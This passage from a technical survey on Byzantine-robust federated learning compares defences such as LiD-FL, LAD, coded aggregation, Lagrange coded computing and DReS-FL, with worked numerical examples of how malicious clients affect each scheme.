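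Voting on predictions does not help clients whose knowledge is rare. If one hospital in 1,000 treats a particular disease, only 1 per cent of subsets of ten hospitals include it. The other 99 per cent of models are trained without data on the disease and will outvote the rest. The method is also better suited to tasks with a short list of possible answers, because two honest models that each write a paragraph will rarely produce the same one.

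### Keeping several models when most clients are malicious

An ensemble needs most of its models to be clean. Liu, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *LiD-FL*, drop that requirement by asking for less. Their server returns a short list of models and guarantees only that at least one is good. Each round has five steps:

1. The server picks one model from the list at random and sends it to one randomly chosen client.
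2. The client trains the model on its own data and returns an update.
3. The server applies the update and adds the new model to the list.
4. Every client receives the list, tests each model on its own validation data and votes for the one with the lowest loss. Byzantine clients vote as they like.
5. The server removes the model with the fewest votes.

If γ is the honest share of clients, the list must hold at least 1/γ models, rounded down. For example, if 30 per cent of clients are honest, the list needs three models. Step 3 adds a fourth. If all the honest clients vote for the same model, the attackers could remove it only by giving each of the other three at least 30 per cent of the votes. That would take at least 90 per cent of the votes, and the attackers have only 70 per cent. If most clients are honest, a list of one is enough.

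Progress is slow because a round definitely helps only when the server picks the best model on the list and an honest client. With three models and 30 per cent honest clients, this happens in one round in ten. Every client must also download and test four models per round. Liu and colleagues suggest replacing the single client's update with several robust averages, which did better in a preliminary experiment.

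They prove that the best model on the list approaches the optimum, up to an error that depends on gradient noise and the accuracy of the clients' tests. The proof assumes that the loss is strongly convex, that a lower bound on the share of honest clients is known, and that every client's data comes from the same distribution. In their image-classification experiments, the method withstood a malicious majority, including when training neural networks, whose losses are not convex.

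The assumption that clients have similar data ensures that honest clients largely agree on which model is best. If their data differ, a model that suits a few of them can be kept, while the best compromise gets too few votes and is discarded. A model in which an attacker has hidden a backdoor can also have low loss on validation data, so honest clients may vote for it.

Liu and colleagues leave the final choice from the list to each client, which can test the models on its own data. In the earlier example with clients at 0, 1 and 5, no single answer could be close to both possible targets, 0.5 and 3, but a list can contain both. The client at 1 would pick 0.5 even if the honest clients were those at 1 and 5 and the correct target were 3, because 0.5 fits its own data better. A company that wants one model for all its users, or a new hospital with no labelled records, could not choose this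 way and would need trusted examples from somewhere else.

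## Restoring redundancy by sharing or encoding client data

A server can do without copies of the clients' data if it uses trusted examples or votes on predictions. It could also try to restore some of the copies. Fewer than 2f + 1 copies cannot guarantee exact recovery, but they can make honest gradients more similar, which helps robust aggregation.

### A few copies and a robust rule

Li, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Training*, propose a method called LAD. Before training, the server divides the dataset into n parts and gives every worker all of them. Each round then has three steps:

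1. The server arranges the parts in a circle in random order and gives each worker a different starting place, also at random.
2. Each worker computes the gradients of r consecutive parts and sends their average, so exactly r workers compute each part.
3. The server combines the n averages with a κ-robust rule, such as the trimmed mean.

Suppose four parts have gradients of 1, 2, 3 and 6. Their average is 3 and their mean squared distance from it is 3.5. If each worker averages two parts, the possible reports are 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3.5, 4 and 4.5. Their average is still 3, but the mean squared distance falls to 1.17, a third of what it was. In general, repetition multiplies the honest spread by

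(n − r) / (r(n − 1))

Averaging r independent draws would divide the spread by r. Because a worker never draws the same part twice, the spread is also multiplied by (n − r)/(n − 1). Workers with many parts therefore average over nearly the same data. With 100 workers, about a third of the spread remains at r = 3, 9 per cent at r = 10 and 4 per cent at r = 20. At r = 100, all honest reports are the same.

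Unlike bucketing, LAD has the workers do the averaging, so f Byzantine workers still supply only f of the n reports. LAD also has none of the groups that an attacker can capture in DETOX, and small rounding differences do little harm.

### How much a small r achieves

Li, Allouah and colleagues compare their error bound for LAD with the bound in *Fixing by Mixing* for robust aggregation without repetition. With 100 workers, 65 of them honest, and κ = 1.5, LAD's bound is smaller when r is at least 3.

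That threshold is a rough guide, because both bounds leave out constant factors. At r = 1, LAD is the same as ordinary robust aggregation, yet the two formulas give 2.6 and 1.5 in the same units. The convergence theorem also has a condition that, in this example, narrowly fails at r = 3 and holds from r = 4. κ = 1.5 is optimistic, since no rule can achieve a κ below 1.17 with 35 Byzantine workers. The trimmed mean's guaranteed κ would be about 15, and the theorem would require r to be at least 25.

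The experiment is more encouraging. Li, Allouah and colleagues trained a linear regression model with 100 workers, 20 of which were Byzantine and multiplied their messages by −2. LAD did better than the trimmed mean alone, with or without nearest-neighbour mixing, and the gain grew with r. DRACO did best, but needed each worker to compute 41 gradients. With r = 20, LAD came very close to DRACO's performance with about half the computation.

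The experiment tested a single simple attack on a small problem, with one example in each part. It also used a trimmed mean with its parameter set to 0.1. By the usual definition, this drops ten values from each end, too few for 20 attackers, so both LAD and the method it was compared with may have been weaker than necessary.

Giving every worker the whole dataset takes a lot of storage. Li, Xiao and Skoglund (2025), in *Coded Robust Aggregation for Distributed Learning under Byzantine Attacks*, describe an earlier method that splits the dataset into parts and gives each worker only some of them, chosen so that every pair of workers shares about the same number. For example, if there are 100 workers and 100 parts, and each worker holds 20 parts, any two workers have about four in common. They also find that the final error falls as redundancy rises.

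In both methods, the server starts with the data. Li, Allouah and colleagues distinguish their problem from federated learning. They give an example of heterogeneous data collected from different regions, but still assume that the server can give all of it to every worker.

### Sharing records between institutions

Hospitals with permission to share records could imitate LAD without each sending its records to all the others. Suppose nine hospitals form a ring and each sends its records to the next two, so that three hospitals hold each set of records. If the order of the ring is random, the formula gives an average spread of a quarter of the original.

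If only one hospital is compromised, the ring has no advantage over DRACO, which also needs three copies of each record and recovers the exact gradient. With three compromised hospitals, DRACO would need seven copies, so seven of the nine hospitals would see each record. The ring would still need only three, but its result would be approximate.

LAD's guarantee does not carry over directly to hospitals that exchange records only once, because it relies on new random assignments in every round and these hospitals keep the same neighbours throughout. Li, Xiao and Skoglund also fix the allocation in advance, but they assume that a different random set of workers is Byzantine in each round, whereas a compromised hospital is more likely to stay compromised.

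Sharing can also spread false data. The client from earlier replaces the example 3 with 51, so its gradient is −46 instead of 2. Without sharing, eight hospitals report 2 and one reports −46, and a trimmed mean that drops one value from each end returns 2. In the ring, three hospitals include the false example, and each reports (2 + 2 − 46)/3 = −14. The trimmed mean removes only one of these reports and returns −2.6, which moves the model the wrong way. The median would still return 2, but with five copies of each example it would fail too, because five of the nine reports would include the false one.

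### Mixing the data before sending it

Hospitals or phones could instead disguise their data before sharing them. In *Coded Federated Learning* (2020), each client multiplies its dataset by a random matrix that it keeps secret, so each coded example is a weighted sum of the client's real ones. The server adds up the coded datasets from all clients and computes gradients on the total to make up for clients that are slow to reply. *Coded Computing for Low-Latency Federated Learning over Wireless Edge Networks* (2020) uses a similar method and analyses how much private information the coded data reveal.

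These schemes are designed to tolerate slow clients, not dishonest ones. A Byzantine client could send false coded data, and the server cannot separate it from the rest after adding everyone's data together.

*Data Encoding for Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Optimization* (2019) distinguishes defences that encode gradients, such as DRACO, from those that encode the data. The main example of the second kind is Lagrange coded computing, which Yu, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Lagrange Coded Computing*. It can hide the data completely from a limited number of workers and still correct false answers.

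### Correcting false answers with a polynomial

Suppose a client holds the number 3 and wants five others to compute its square without learning the number. The client picks a random number, say 2, and sends client j the share 3 + 2j. Each client is supposed to square its share and report the result to the server, but client 4 reports a false value.

| | Client 1 | Client 2 | Client 3 | Client 4 | Client 5 |
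|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 |
| Correct square | 25 | 49 | 81 | 121 | 169 |
| Report | 25 | 49 | 81 | 100 | 169 |

No two reports are equal, so no value would win a majority vote. But the correct squares all lie on the quadratic (3 + 2j)² = 9 + 12j + 4j². The server looks for a quadratic that passes through at least four of the five reports. Any four include at least three honest ones, and three points determine a quadratic, so only the correct quadratic fits. At j = 0 it equals 9, the square of the secret number.

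In ordinary arithmetic, a share can reveal something about the secret, so the clients work in a finite field, where numbers wrap around at a prime p as hours do on a clock. If the random number is equally likely to be any value in the field, so is each share, whatever the secret is. Two clients who compare shares can still work out the line and recover the secret, 3. Protecting the secret from larger groups of colluding clients requires more random numbers, which raise the degree of the polynomial.

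The data can also be split into K blocks, with a single polynomial passing through all of them. If T clients may pool their shares without learning anything, S may fail to reply and f may lie, Yu and colleagues prove that the method works when

n ≥ deg · (K + T − 1) + S + 2f + 1

where deg is the degree of the polynomial function that the clients compute. The example has deg = 2, K = 1, T = 1, S = 0 and f = 1, so it needs five clients.

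Each extra attacker therefore requires two more clients, whereas DRACO requires two more copies of every gradient. For linear regression, the gradient is a quadratic function of the data. With 45 workers, five of them Byzantine, and no privacy requirement, the formula allows K = 18, so each worker handles one eighteenth of the data. The total work is then 2.5 times the amount without redundancy, compared with 11 times for DRACO. Hiding the data from any five colluding workers lowers K to 13 and raises the total work to about 3.5 times the amount without redundancy.

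This is consistent with DRACO's lower bound, which applies when workers compute gradients on the original data and treat the gradient function as a black box. Yu and colleagues have workers compute on mixtures of the data and use the fact that the function is a polynomial. In their linear regression experiments with 40 workers, their method was up to 13 times as fast as training without coding, but they tested it only with slow workers, not attackers.

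### Secret sharing between clients

In Lagrange coded computing, a central machine usually encodes the data. Shao, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *DReS-FL*, have the clients do it themselves:

1. Each client rounds its data to whole numbers, hides them with random numbers and sends a different share to every other client.
2. In each round, the server sends out the model. The clients use a common random seed to select shares in the same positions.
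3. Each client computes a gradient on its selected shares and returns the result.
4. The server finds the polynomial that fits the results and reads off the true gradient for the original examples.

Every client works on an encoded version of everyone's data. The server recovers the same kind of gradient it would get from a batch drawn from all the clients' data, so differences between clients no longer bias the result.

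Shao and colleagues tested this with 20 clients, each holding images mostly from one or a few classes. About half the clients were almost always absent. The table shows average accuracy over five runs.

| Dataset | Federated Averaging | DReS-FL | Training on pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.2% | 97.4% | 98.0% |
| EMNIST | 71.5% | 78.0% | 82.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.5% | 90.3% | 90.4% |

EMNIST contains handwritten letters and digits. For CIFAR-10, a pretrained network turned the images into features, and the clients trained only a small network on those features.

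The small networks reflect the method's main limitation. The gradient must be a polynomial, so Shao and colleagues replaced the usual activation functions between layers with squaring. If L layers use squaring, the gradient has degree 2^(L+1). Their two-layer networks had degree 8, but ten layers would give degree 2,048. Even with K = 1 and no protection against clients that lie or fail to reply, the server would then need replies from 2,049 clients.

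The finite field must also be large enough that the results never wrap around. Shao and colleagues used primes of about 200 or 440 bits, so each number a client sends takes roughly 6 to 14 times the space of a standard 32-bit number. Running more than one SGD step per round would raise the degree further. Clients exchange data only once, so over a long run this uses less traffic than secure aggregation, which requires clients to exchange new random numbers every round.

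With K = 1, as in these tests, each client stores encoded data as large as all the clients' datasets combined and does as much work per round as one machine training on the whole batch. This matches the repetition in DRACO with r = n. A larger K reduces the work, but the server then needs more replies.

### How many attackers encoded data could withstand

Shao and colleagues designed their system for clients that drop out, not for Byzantine clients. For degree 8 and K = 1, the formula from Yu and colleagues gives the number of false replies that could be tolerated if all of the same 20 clients answered.

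| Colluders who learn nothing (T) | Replies needed if all are honest | False replies the server can correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 5 |
| 2 | 17 | 1 |
| 3 | 25 | Impossible with 20 clients |

Any two of the five attackers in the first row could combine their shares and recover every honest client's data. Protecting both the model and the data from f colluding attackers requires T to be at least f, and the condition becomes n ≥ 10f + 1. Twenty clients can therefore withstand only one attacker, because withstanding two would require 21 clients.

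Absences reduce the margin further. In the tests by Shao and colleagues, fewer than ten clients were expected to reply in an average round, and nine replies were needed just to find the polynomial, so there were too few to correct even one false reply.

The formula also assumes that each client prepares its shares correctly. A Byzantine client could send shares that do not lie on one polynomial. Honest clients would then return inconsistent results, and the server might see more apparent errors than it can correct. To prevent this, the clients would need to check that their shares were consistent without seeing the data. Consistent shares of false examples would still pass this check, and the false examples would be harder to catch than false records shared openly because nobody else could inspect them.

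To avoid the problems of finite fields, *Balancing Privacy and Robustness in Coded Computing Under Profiled Workers* (2026) adapts a numerically stable form of Lagrange coding to workers that may return false results or try to learn private data. The server must know in advance which group contains all the unreliable workers, though not which members of that group are Byzantine. A hospital consortium might know which of its members have weak security, but a service that anyone can join would not.

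### Redundancy in the updates

Other federated schemes encode the clients' updates instead of their data. In *ByzSecAgg* (2023), each client splits its update into K pieces and sends encoded shares to the others. The server uses distances between updates to choose a consistent group, and each client then adds up its shares of the chosen updates. The server can recover the sum from K + T + 2f replies, which is 20 when K, T and f are all 5. Egger and Bitar use the same kind of error correction in their private version of nearest-neighbour mixing.

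This redundancy prevents Byzantine clients from falsifying the addition. It does not show whether an update was correct when its owner first shared it, so the server still needs robust aggregation.

Redundant data would also simplify secure aggregation. *On Secure Gradient Coding with Uncoded Groupwise Keys* (2026) notes that federated systems need two rounds of communication to handle clients that drop out, but one round is enough if the machines hold overlapping data.

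None of these schemes recovers exact gradients for an ordinary deep network while keeping each client's data hidden from several colluding attackers. The literature is large, so such a scheme may exist elsewhere in it.
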